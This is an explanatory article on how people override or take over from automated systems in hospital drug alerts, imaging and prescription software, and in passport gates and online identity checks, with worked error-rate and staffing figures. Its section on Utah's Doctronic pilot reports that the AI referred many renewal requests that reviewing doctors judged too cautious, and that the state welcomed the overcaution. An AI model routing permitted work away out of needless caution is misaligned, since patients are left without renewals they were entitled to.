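# Human override and fallback in clinical decision support and public identity checks

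## What overrides and fallbacks are

Hospitals use software to warn doctors about risky prescriptions, and border agencies use it to compare travellers' faces with their passport photographs. In both settings, people can correct the software or take over from it. An *override* is a person's decision to act against what an automated system decided or recommended. A *fallback* is the way a case is handled when the system fails, is unavailable or cannot decide, or when the person concerned refuses to use it.

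Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians alerts, scores, readings of images or advice about a particular patient. For example, when a doctor in the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul orders two grams of ceftriaxone, an antibiotic, an alert about the patient's kidneys appears before the doctor confirms the order. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert by carrying on, without giving a reason. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reports that this alert appeared 1,379 times between August 2019 and June 2020.

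If an eGate, an automatic barrier with a passport reader and a camera, stays shut for a traveller at a British airport, the fallback is a nearby desk where an officer examines the passport and the traveller's face. The British government's guidance page *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)* lists common reasons for sending travellers to the desk, including a fault in the gate, a damaged passport chip, and a face that has changed since the photograph.

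An override replaces the machine's answer, while a fallback supplies one when the machine gives none. An officer at a passport gate may have to do either. If the gate could not read the passport's chip, it compared no faces, and the officer has to make the comparison without a result from the gate. If the gate did compare the faces and found too little likeness, an officer who admits the traveller overrides that result. The difference matters when the officer misjudges a face. After a chip failure, the officer made the mistake unaided, but after a mismatch, the gate's result may have influenced the judgement.

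Gates also refuse people for reasons unrelated to faces. *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2024), by the United Kingdom's independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, reports on visits to three airports in May 2023. At Luton and Stansted, many referrals came from old Home Office records of unsuccessful applications to stay in the country, even where a later application had succeeded. The number of travellers a gate turns away is therefore a poor guide to how often its face comparison fails. Neal also describes a monitoring officer who watches the gates on a screen and has some power to intervene. That officer can override a gate by stopping someone it would let through.

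A fallback can serve a whole border as well as a single traveller. The European Union's Entry/Exit System, which replaces passport stamps with biometric checks for visitors from outside the EU, became fully operational on 10 April 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *How the entry/exit system works*. Article 21 of the law behind the system, in the chapter *Entry and Use of Data by Competent Authorities* (2017), sets out "fall-back procedures". If the central system fails, border posts store the data in a national interface, or locally if that fails too, and enter it centrally once the system works again.

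Operators may also switch to the fallback while the automated system is still working. Euronews (2026) quoted Justine Coutard, deputy chief executive of the Paris airports company ADP, as saying during early trials that staff returned to manual procedures whenever waits became excessive. A fallback can also be as good a check as the automated one. In *Border Force letter about eGates*, Steve Dann, writing as the agency's chief operating officer, called gates and manual checks "two methods of conducting the same process".

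### How an alert arises

A drug alert appears when an order breaks a rule. At the Seoul hospital, a commercial supplier maintains a database of rules on dose, age, allergy, kidney function and interactions between pairs of drugs, and updates it weekly. When a doctor enters an order, the software checks the order and the patient's record against the rules for that drug. Park and colleagues counted 39,286 alerts on 374,133 orders, about one for every ten orders.

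Rules of this kind are designed for the typical patient. A dose above the usual ceiling may be a slip or may be what a very sick person needs, and the rule gives the same warning either way. Other decision-support tools use a statistical model instead of a rule. The model estimates a risk, such as the chance that a patient is developing a dangerous infection, and the tool raises an alert when the estimate passes a cut-off. Someone has to choose that cut-off, and a lower one catches more true cases but also causes more false alarms.

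### How a face comparison works

Biometric systems involve the same choice. Greg Fiumara, who evaluates fingerprint software at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how these systems work in NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors*. The software first turns an image of a face or finger into a mathematical description called a *template*. When the person comes back, it makes a new template from a new image and compares the two to produce a *similarity score*. If the score is above the *match threshold*, the system declares that both samples came from the same person.

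A matching system can wrongly treat two people as one (a *false match*) or fail to recognise the right person (a *false non-match*). Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer but false non-matches more common. Fiumara experienced false non-matches at an American airport, where one kiosk after another failed to match his face with his passport photograph. His fallback was another kiosk, in a corner, which accepted him because less light there bounced off his shaved head.

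An organisation sets the threshold according to which error it fears more. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which cover services that check who someone is before opening an account, allow at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons of different people, but as many as one false non-match in 100 comparisons of the same person. The guidelines don't cover passport gates, but their figures show what kinds of cases reach the officers who handle refusals. Suppose 10,000 honest people and one impostor are checked. At those rates, the software would refuse about 100 of the honest people, and almost certainly the impostor too, unless he closely resembles the person whose document he carries. An officer who overrode every refusal would be right about 99 times in 100, but would let in every impostor the software had caught.

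The officer cannot tell from the similarity score alone whether a refused person is an impostor, because the score measures likeness, and the chance that the person is an impostor also depends on how many impostors turn up.

### One-to-one verification and watchlist identification

The checks described so far are *one-to-one verification*, in which a person claims an identity and the system compares them with one stored record. In *watchlist identification*, the system compares a face with many stored faces to see whether the person is on a list. The person makes no claim and may be walking past a camera. NIST explains that this search returns a list of likely candidates with their scores.

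More comparisons mean more chances of error. If each comparison has a false match risk *f* and the list holds *N* faces, the chance that an innocent passer-by matches at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, if the comparisons are independent. With *f* at one in 10,000 and 10,000 faces on the list, the chance is about 63%. Real search systems are more complicated than a string of separate comparisons, but this is why a threshold that suits a phone would be useless for a large watchlist. Operators have to set a stricter threshold, which makes them miss more of the people they are looking for.

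One-to-many searches are therefore usually judged by the share of whole searches that point to the wrong person. NIST limits this share to one in 1,000 for services that search their existing accounts for duplicates, and forbids them to reject an applicant because of such a search until a person has reviewed the result. A street camera that met the same limit and scanned 50,000 faces a day would still flag around 50 people a day who were not on the watchlist.

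The human reviewer's job depends on the setting. At a passport gate, the reviewer mostly admits rightful holders whom the machine refused. With a watchlist, the reviewer has to catch a false match before it leads to the questioning of a stranger who never asked for a check. A watchlist also has no fallback for a miss, because nobody sends a passer-by to a desk when the camera fails to recognise him.

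### Four outcomes

A system's output is either right or wrong, and the person either accepts or overrides it. For the drug alerts in the table below, an alert was right if it suited the patient's condition. The last column gives results from Seoul, where a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the medical records behind 382 alerts.

| Outcome | With a drug alert | With a passport gate's refusal | Alerts in the Seoul sample |
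|---|---|---|---|
| Right output accepted | The doctor changes a harmful order | The officer stops an impostor | 13 |
| Wrong output accepted (error of commission) | The doctor changes a sound order | The officer stops the rightful holder | 8 |
| Right output overridden (mistaken override) | The doctor keeps a harmful order | The officer admits an impostor | 15 |
| Wrong output overridden (correct override) | The doctor keeps a sound order | The officer admits the rightful holder | 340 |

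In the remaining six cases the reviewers could not decide whether the doctor had responded well.

An *error of commission* means acting on wrong automated advice. An *error of omission* means missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a doctor overlooks a dangerous pair of drugs that no rule covers. The Seoul figures do not include omissions because they cover only cases in which an alert appeared. Both errors can stem from *automation bias*, the tendency to favour an automated system's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. *Alert fatigue* has the opposite effect, making people less attentive to alerts after many irrelevant ones, so that they start to dismiss the good ones too.

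### Why the override rate is not enough

The share of outputs that people override is the simplest figure to take from a computer log, but it doesn't show whether the overrides were right. For example, two doctors might each receive 100 alerts, of which ten are right, and each override 90. One reads every alert and overrides only the 90 wrong ones. The other dismisses nine in every ten without reading them, and so overrides 81 wrong alerts and nine right ones. Both have an override rate of 90%, but the second doctor heeds only one of the ten valid warnings.

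The Seoul doctors overrode 355 of the 382 alerts in the sample (92.9%). Of those overrides, 340 (96%) were justified, because only 28 of the alerts suited the patient. However, the doctors also overrode 15 of those 28 valid alerts, or more than half. That last figure is shaky because it rests on 28 cases from one emergency department, Park and colleagues deliberately chose 20 alerts that doctors often overrode, and the reviewers agreed only moderately with one another on the alerts and even less on the doctors' responses.

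*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies, in which reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The lowest figure comes from *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys. Doctors there overrode 78.2% of the warnings, a lower rate than in Seoul, but most of the overrides that reviewers examined were unjustified. Two thirds of that sample came from frequent overriders, which may have made the result look worse than ordinary practice. Even so, ranking the two sites by override rate alone would probably put them in the wrong order.

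Override counts taken from a log can also be wrong. In the Seoul sample, 182 alerts were logged as obeyed because the doctor had dropped the order. The record review found that at least 155 of these were overrides, because the doctor had placed the same order again within 48 hours. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, a study of logs from an emergency department with the same record software, could not determine whether the alerts or the overrides were clinically appropriate, because the database held neither the reasons for overrides nor their outcomes.

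Conversely, agreement rates can overstate how much people rely on a system. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use advice from artificial intelligence in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and they point out that a person who agrees with the system may have already thought the same thing. One remedy is to record the person's own judgement first and count only the cases in which it differed from the advice and one of the two was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines two measures for these cases. When the person was initially right and the advice was wrong, *relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the person kept their judgement. When the person was initially wrong and the advice was right, *relative AI reliance* is the share in which the person switched to the advice.

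This method suits drug alerts because the order records what the doctor meant to do before the warning appeared. It is harder to apply to identity checks because the officer at the desk usually meets the traveller after the gate has rejected them, so there is no earlier judgement to compare with the final one.

### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Experimenters who plant wrong advice know the correct answer to every case, so they can measure how often clinicians, or people comparing faces, accept an error and how often they reject a correct result. These experiments don't show whether the same people would behave that way on a busy ward or late in a shift. Researchers can use hospital logs to measure how often doctors override in real work, and review the patients' records to judge whether they should have. Inspectors and field researchers can establish whether anyone is actually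 at the desk or watching the screen, and what that person does there. Police and operators' records of watchlist matches show what staff did after the system flagged someone, but seldom whom it missed. Trials that compare designs can show whether a change to the software or the procedure leads to better decisions. The law specifies what a reviewer must be able to do, but one of the other methods is needed to find out whether reviewers do it.

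## How overrides are built into clinical decision support

How much work an override takes and what the hospital learns from it depend on how the software is set up. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) describes a common arrangement as it worked between 2015 and 2017 at the two hospitals of King Saud University Medical City in Riyadh.

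### One alert from order to log

Suppose a doctor in Riyadh wants to prescribe nine milligrams of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. To make up the dose, the doctor picks tablets of different strengths from a menu, and each strength becomes a separate order for the same drug.

The software compares every new order with the patient's current and past medicines. One rule flags duplicates, so an alert appears when a doctor adds a second strength of warfarin, even though the doctor meant to order both. Alsaidan and colleagues note that a single prescription of this kind can set off several alerts. Local pharmacists had adapted seven of the eleven alert types to the hospitals' own practice, but not the duplicate alert.

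When an alert appears, the doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the alert and leave the order unchanged. To override the alert, the doctor has to choose a reason from a menu, and a box then appears for an explanation in the doctor's own words. The system logs the alert, the response and the reason, and the hospital can produce reports from the log.

The log holds an entry for every override, but most entries don't explain why the doctor overrode the alert. The reason chosen for 43% of overrides was "Physician Approved Override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert. For another 38% it was "No Overridden Reason Selected", which was itself an option on the menu. Doctors typed an explanation for about three overrides in every thousand, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "S" or "CCCC". The extra steps took up doctors' time on millions of alerts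 and gave people reviewing the log very little information.

### Six designs

The Riyadh alert is a *soft stop*, which interrupts the order but lets the doctor dismiss it. A *hard stop* blocks the order unless someone else authorises it. The table compares the typical forms of these two designs and four others, though hospitals vary the details.

| Design | Who decides by default | What the clinician sees, and when | What an override costs | If nobody responds |
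|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive display | The doctor | A line of text on the order screen, before confirming the order | Nothing | The order goes ahead |
| Soft stop | The doctor | A pop-up during ordering | A few clicks, usually with a reason | The order waits |
| Hard stop | The software | A pop-up with no option to continue | Finding someone to authorise the order | The patient does not get the drug |
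| Software as second reader of images | Neither reader alone, if they disagree | The image first, and the software's result later or not at all | Another expert's reading | The case stays open |
| Software that sorts cases | The software, for the order of the queue or the number of readers | A queue that the software has already arranged | Looking for a case the software ranked low | Low-ranked cases wait, or nobody reads them |
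| Language model on request | The clinician | An answer, after asking for one | Nothing | The clinician's own decision stands |

Park and colleagues contrast the Seoul emergency department's passive display with *active* alerts, which require the doctor to click or give a reason before continuing. A passive alert does not interrupt the doctor, but the hospital has no record of why the doctor ignored it, so the Seoul reviewers could not judge some of the doctors' responses. Passive alerts may also tire doctors as pop-ups do, but according to Park and colleagues, researchers have rarely measured this.

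A hard stop protects patients from doctors who click through alerts without reading them, but it delays treatment when the rule is wrong for the patient. Hard stops therefore suit orders that are hardly ever right. Researchers have run trials to see whether the protection is worth the delay. The Riyadh hospitals had no hard stops, even for drug allergies.

### Software that reads or sorts images

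Many breast-screening programmes in Europe have two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and a third reader or a panel settles any disagreement. In the second-reader design, software replaces one of the two radiologists. The remaining radiologist cannot overrule the software alone, because disagreements go to the third reader or panel. This makes a careless override less likely to decide the case, but it takes more of the experts' time. It does not help when the radiologist and the software miss the same cancer, because they agree and no one else reviews the mammogram.

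Software can also sort cases before anyone reads them. In one version, it moves a brain scan with signs of bleeding to the top of the queue, and a radiologist still reads every scan. If the software misses a bleed, the radiologist may read that scan dangerously late. In another version, the software's score determines how many people read an image. Low-risk images get one reader instead of two, or get none, in which case nobody can override the software's result.

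Another design passes cases to a human when the software is not confident. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, discusses software that identifies plasma cells in bone marrow samples, which doctors count to diagnose a blood cancer. If the software gives a cell a 52% chance of being a plasma cell and a 48% chance of being a different type, Gitau would have it pass the cell to an expert without choosing a label. This works only if the software's confidence matches its accuracy, because the expert would not see mistakes the software made confidently. Gitau notes that neural networks for medical images tend to be overconfident.

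### A language model on request

A doctor who consults a language model decides when to ask and can freely ignore the answer. The model can't prevent an oversight if the doctor doesn't think to ask.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a more structured version in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy doctors in the United States diagnosed written cases with help from a customised version of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. One group saw the model's diagnoses before giving their own, and the other answered first. The model then set out where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and commented on each diagnosis.

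The order matters because of *anchoring*, the influence of information that people see before making their own judgement. Studies had found this effect among radiologists who saw an AI result first, but in this trial both orders helped. Doctors averaged 75% with ordinary reference sources, 82% when the model came second and 85% when it came first. The difference between the two orders could easily be chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of ten points.

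Doctors who answered before seeing the model's advice took somewhat longer, at 688 seconds per case against 631, though that difference could also be due to chance. When Everett and colleagues left out six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and was statistically significant. But answering first leaves a record of the doctor's initial judgment. Everett and colleagues used that record to find that scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after the doctor saw the model's answer and fell in 8%.

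The doctors gave the model their own answers along with the case, so its second opinion was not really independent. In a sample of these cases, the model's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should probably give the model only the case. The trial used written cases, so it can't show whether doctors on a ward would spend the extra minute.

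### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as medical devices, while the law exempts the rest. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is non-binding guidance on where the agency draws the line. Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
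2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language who should use the software, what information it needs, how the algorithm works and how well it performed in testing. The output should also show relevant information about the particular patient, including any missing or corrupted data. Developers can meet the criterion in other ways. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test whether users can follow the explanation.

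One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests what to do after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and described its purpose clearly. It still fails, because the doctor cannot see which parts of the patient's record it used or which factors most influenced the recommendation. The doctor also lacks the details to judge whether the results would hold for other patients.

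An alert about two interacting drugs can meet the criteria, since a doctor can look up the interaction. Software that reads or sorts scans fails the first criterion no matter how well its makers explain it. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also fails, because the doctor has too little time to check it. Software that fails can still be sold, but the FDA oversees it as a device.

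The FDA justifies its rule on urgent decisions by citing automation bias, which it links to errors of both commission and omission. It argues that the bias gets worse under time pressure because people cannot weigh other information. The agency published its revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the revision moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth but left the FDA's overall approach unchanged. The FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as urgent.

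The revised guidance also covers software that offers only one recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. The doctor then has no alternatives on the screen to compare, so it is more important that the doctor can check the basis of the recommendation.

The test concerns what a doctor could check, but many doctors may not check. It also addresses only one of the two ways of misusing advice. A full explanation may help a doctor who trusts the software too much, but it won't help one who dismisses the alert without reading it.

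### When the system is down

Hospitals prepare for computer failures with *downtime procedures*. Typically, staff write orders on paper and look up patients in a read-only copy of recent records. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists must check for allergies and drug interactions themselves. When the system is working again, staff enter the paper orders, much as border posts upload stored data after a failure of the EU's Entry/Exit System. Alerts may then appear for drugs that patients have already taken.

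Paper becomes a weaker fallback once people stop using it. The Riyadh hospitals gave up handwritten prescriptions when they introduced electronic ordering in May 2015, so a doctor who joined later might write their first paper prescription there during an outage. Hospitals can reduce that risk by having doctors practise paper prescribing.

A partial failure can be harder to handle than a complete one. If the alerts stop but the ordering screen still works, nobody knows to switch to the fallback, and a doctor who sees no alert may assume the order is safe. The FDA's advice to show missing data helps with a smaller version of this problem. If the software shows that it has no kidney results for a patient, the doctor can look for them.

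### Software that acts alone: the Utah pilot

An outage sends every case to the staff at once, but software that makes decisions by itself hands over only some cases, so patients depend on the rules for choosing which ones. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has been testing an AI system in Utah that is meant eventually to renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules during the pilot. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025, contains the terms.

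The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on an approved list. It cannot start or change a treatment, or renew controlled substances. Patients first verify their identity through an outside company and send a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a prescription database for a more recent version, then asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal.

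A case can reach a doctor in several ways:

- The system must refer cases that are complex, fall outside the guidelines or contain conflicting information, such as a newer prescription with a different dose.
- Patients can ask for a doctor at any point.
- Pharmacists, who can see that a renewal came from an AI, can send it to a Doctronic doctor.

The agreement has a weaker fallback for patients whom the system cannot identify or whose label it cannot read. They get a message saying the system cannot help and an email address for technical support, so someone about to run out of blood-pressure tablets would have to find a doctor on their own. Other refusals can lead directly to a doctor, as when a reporter for Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) was refused a renewal and transferred to a video call.

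Under the agreement, human review is supposed to shrink in three phases. Doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. They then review 5–10% of renewals each month. Later accounts differ on the details. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the first two limits as 250 and 1,000 requests for each group of medicines, which would mean far more review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in the second phase.

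The change from the first phase to the second matters most for overrides. In the first phase, the patient gets no renewal until a doctor approves it. In the second, the patient may already have taken the tablets when the doctor finds a mistake, so the doctor can warn the patient but cannot stop the renewal.

The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a doctor, and the reviewers considered 31% of these referrals too cautious. Out of every 1,000 cases, that would be about 65 renewal recommendations that reviewers didn't agree with and 87 referrals they considered too cautious.

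When the first reviewer wanted more information before approving a renewal, a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two approved. This measure is generous because it counts a renewal as appropriate even if one doctor had doubts. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and relied on information that the AI had collected, so they could easily miss something it hadn't asked about. Some may have agreed with a recommendation because it was already in front of them. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the medical licensing board, reports that the state has since started an independent evaluation and that officials removed one drug from the list.

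Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That would reduce unnecessary referrals, but it would probably also let more bad renewals through unless the system got better at telling safe cases from unsafe ones. Utah's AI office, however, called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

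Far fewer patients may be getting renewals through the AI than one would expect from these percentages. Nonalgorithmic cites company data, published by the radio station KUER, showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, or about a quarter, between January and September. The 72% may leave out people who gave up or could not verify their identity or prescription. If so, the outcomes for those people matter at least as much as how often doctors agree with the AI.

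About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misleading the system, but the office thought harm to ordinary users was unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

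In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. State officials refused, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal. That argument applies only to the first phase. To justify the later phases, the state needs evidence that the AI refers the right cases to a doctor when no doctor checks the rest.

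The FDA may not ask for that evidence. Its guidance treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a medical device, but *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the agency has signalled it does not plan to intervene in Utah. In October, the state approved three more health pilots that could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

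## How fallbacks are built into one-to-one identity checks

A doctor who can override a drug alert is already at the screen when it appears, but someone proving their identity online may never deal with a member of staff, so the service has to decide in advance which cases should reach a person. SP 800-63A-4, a volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, sets out detailed rules for this. NIST wrote them mainly for US federal agencies and the companies that check identities on their behalf. Many of the rules on fallbacks are recommendations, marked by "should", rather than requirements, marked by "shall".

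### One application, step by step

Suppose a woman who has recently married and changed her surname applies for an online account with a government agency. The whole check can run without staff:

1. She photographs her driving licence with her phone. Software checks that a real card is in front of the camera, looks for signs of forgery and compares the barcode with the printed text.
2. The service compares her name, date of birth and other details with official or other credible records. It also searches death records, in case someone is using a dead person's identity.
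3. She takes a selfie, and software tests whether the camera is looking at a live person.
4. Face-matching software compares the selfie with the photograph on the licence and produces a similarity score.
5. If the score is above the threshold, the service opens the account and sends a notice to a confirmed address or phone number. If it is below, the service rejects her or refers her to another route.

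Each step can fail. NIST limits false non-matches in face comparison to one in 100, but it allows document-inspection software to reject one in ten genuine documents and accept one in ten fraudulent ones. A service that met these limits exactly would turn away about ten times as many honest people over their documents as over their faces.

The test for a live person must let through fewer than 7% of attempts to fool the camera, such as with a mask or a printed photograph. Attackers can also bypass the camera and feed a fake video into the connection. NIST requires services to look for signs of this, such as software that imitates a camera, but warns that live capture and tests for a live person can't stop every such attack.

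The woman in the example would probably fail at the second step, because her licence shows her old surname and the official records may show the new one. She might not find out why, because NIST tells services to prevent rejected applicants from working out which of their details were correct. A thief could use that information to correct stolen data, but withholding it also makes it harder for an honest applicant to fix the problem.

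### Routes after a failure

| Route | When it helps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Another attempt | The first photo was dark or blurred | An impostor gets another attempt too |
| Another biometric or document | The face or the first document will not pass | The applicant may not have one |
| A code sent by post | The applicant has no suitable camera, or refuses a face scan | A relative may open the letter |
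| A video call with an agent | A person needs to judge the face or the papers | It takes staff time, and the video may be fake |
| A visit in person | The applicant cannot complete the check online | The applicant has to travel |
| Someone who vouches for the applicant | The applicant lacks documents | The person vouching must pass an identity check first |

The simplest fallback is another attempt, which works when the cause was temporary. The British guidance *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)* mentions travellers who kept their glasses on or did not keep looking at the screen until it turned green. Another attempt works badly when the traveller's face has changed. *eGates in airports*, a review of 40 studies by Papavasileiou, Paraskevas and Edmunds (2025), describes interviews by Keshtgar and colleagues with 50 people who had had jaw surgery. Most reported trouble at automatic gates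 because their faces no longer matched their passports. Retrying would not help them much, and allowing three attempts could roughly triple an impostor's chance of a false match.

A second biometric can help people who repeatedly fail face checks. Papavasileiou and colleagues also cite Cantarero and colleagues, who studied gates at the Madrid and Barcelona airports in 2013. After the gates began to use more than one biometric, the share of passengers who could use them rose from 85.45% to 95.22%, leaving staff with about a third as many people to handle. Accepting a match on either biometric weakens security, however, because an impostor then has two chances of a false match.

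NIST also allows routes without automatic face comparison. A service can post a code to an address it has confirmed with an official source, and the applicant enters the code online. The code may stay valid for 21 days in the contiguous United States. Because post is slow, this route is poorly suited to criminals who want to open thousands of accounts, but NIST acknowledges that it offers less protection against family members and people who redirect someone else's mail.

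On a video call, an agent compares the applicant's face with the document by eye. The service must include unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object in front of their face, because they may expose a fake video. Agents must also learn to spot signs that someone is coercing or coaching the applicant. If an applicant starts online and has to finish in person, the service can issue a code that links the two sessions.

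A *trusted referee* is someone specially trained to decide a case when the applicant cannot meet the usual requirements. For the woman with the new surname, a referee could look at her marriage certificate. Services must test their referees every year on comparing faces, and the training must reflect realistic attacks, including impersonation by relatives and twins. An *applicant reference* is a person who vouches for the applicant, such as a shelter worker who knows a homeless man without papers. The reference must prove their own identity to at least the same standard, and the service must record their role.

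NIST requires services to document how they handle exceptions. It only recommends that they use trusted referees and accept references, except for applicants under 18, for whom they must accept references. Every service must also have a procedure for complaints about failed checks and delays that is easy to find and use. A service could therefore follow the standard and still leave the woman with only a complaints form. This matters more for food rations, which some Indian states release only after a biometric check, than for an online account that a person can do without for a while.

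### Who reaches a person

In most one-to-one designs, unlike with a watchlist, staff see the people the software rejects. A genuine applicant who fails the face comparison may get a video call or an appointment, where an agent can correct the mistake. An impostor who passes gets an account without staff review.

The main safeguard against a false acceptance is the notice sent at the end of the process. It must name the service, give the date of the check and explain how to dispute it, so that a victim of identity theft can report that they never applied. But the notice works only if the victim reads it and acts on it, and by then the impostor already has the account. The notice may also go to a phone number, which a criminal may have taken over, so NIST recommends checking whether the number has recently moved to another device. The notice doesn't help if the criminal invented the identity,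 because there is no victim to report the fraud.

This difference affects which errors an organisation learns about. The service can count the rejected customers who complain, but an accepted impostor has every reason to keep quiet. A manager who adjusted the system in response to complaints would tend to make it more lenient, without seeing any resulting rise in accepted impostors. NIST recommends hiring outsiders to attack the system and having people review the software's decisions about whether images are fake. Both measures could reveal some of the missing errors. Staff could also check a random sample of accepted applications, although they would need a better test than the one the impostor had already passed.

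Referees' records have a similar imbalance. Referees must log why the case came to them, what evidence they saw and what they decided, but they must give reasons only if they turn the applicant down. A referee who accepts someone after a failed face comparison has overridden the software, but need not explain why. Requiring a reason might not achieve much here either, since the reasons that doctors in Riyadh entered were mostly useless. Still, an auditor would find it easier to question a mistaken rejection than a mistaken acceptance.

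### Moving the threshold

The table uses invented figures to show how changing the match threshold shifts errors between genuine people and impostors. Each day, 100,000 genuine people apply, along with 100 impostors carrying other people's documents. The impostors succeed much more often than one time in 10,000 because that limit applies to comparisons between different people in general, while these impostors chose documents belonging to people they resemble.

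| Threshold | Genuine people rejected | Impostors accepted by software | Impostors rejected by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 10 | 90 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 5 | 95 |
| High | 2,000 | 2 | 98 |

Raising the threshold from medium to high stops three more impostors at the software check and sends 1,000 more honest people to the fallback. Whether the change is worthwhile depends partly on how often staff accept impostors. If all the rejected impostors try the fallback and staff wrongly accept one in five, 24 impostors get in at the medium threshold, five through the software and 19 through the staff. At the high threshold, the total is about 22.

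Tired staff could wipe out that small gain, because they now have nearly twice as many cases to check, almost all involving honest people. If the share of impostors they accept rises from 20% to 23%, the total number of impostors accepted at the high threshold is nearly 25, and the stricter setting has made the whole system slightly less secure. An organisation that tests only its software would not detect this.

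The threshold also affects some groups more than others. Face-matching software may work less well for people of a certain age, sex or skin tone. NIST requires a single fixed threshold for everyone and allows error rates for any group to be at most 25% worse than the overall rate. If the software wrongly rejects 100 in every 10,000 people overall, it may reject up to 125 in every 10,000 from one group. People in that group will need the fallback more often, so a slow fallback affects them more.

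### How many staff a fallback needs

NIST does not give a handling time for fallback cases, so the following calculation rests on assumed figures. Take the 100,000 genuine users a day again, with a false non-match rate of 1%, and leave the impostors aside. The number of people who need the fallback is

100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 a day.

Suppose 1,000 cases a day each need a video call that takes an agent ten minutes, including notes. An agent who spends six hours of a shift on calls can handle 36 cases a day, so the service needs 28 agents, who can handle up to 1,008.

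That is enough only if the calls arrive evenly. If half of the calls, 500, came within two hours, the 28 agents could answer only 336 in that time, even if all the agents were on duty. The last caller in the queue would wait about an hour.

Suppose the false non-match rate doubles to 2%, perhaps because the service raised its threshold or an update made the software worse. There are now 2,000 cases a day, and 992 of them are still waiting at the end of the first day. After five days the backlog is 4,960, and a new applicant has to wait almost five working days. The service would need 56 agents to keep up. If the rate then fell back to 1% and the service still had 28 agents, which is only enough for an average day, they could handle just eight extra cases a day and would take 620 working days to clear the backlog.

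The manager could instead tell agents to spend five minutes on each call. The same 28 people could then handle 2,016 cases a day, and no queue would form. But their decisions would get worse, which is much harder to see than a queue.

Document failures could make all these numbers larger. At NIST's limit of one genuine document rejected in ten, 10,000 of the 100,000 users would fail the document check. Most could probably pass with a better photograph, but if they all needed a ten-minute call, the service would have to employ 278 agents just to handle those calls. Airports make the same calculation when they decide how many officers to put at the desks beside their passport gates.

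### Refusing the face check

Some people need a fallback because they refuse the automated check. NIST's rules require a service to get an applicant's explicit consent before it collects a biometric. They only recommend that the service offer more than one way to prove identity, so an applicant who refuses may have to go without the service.

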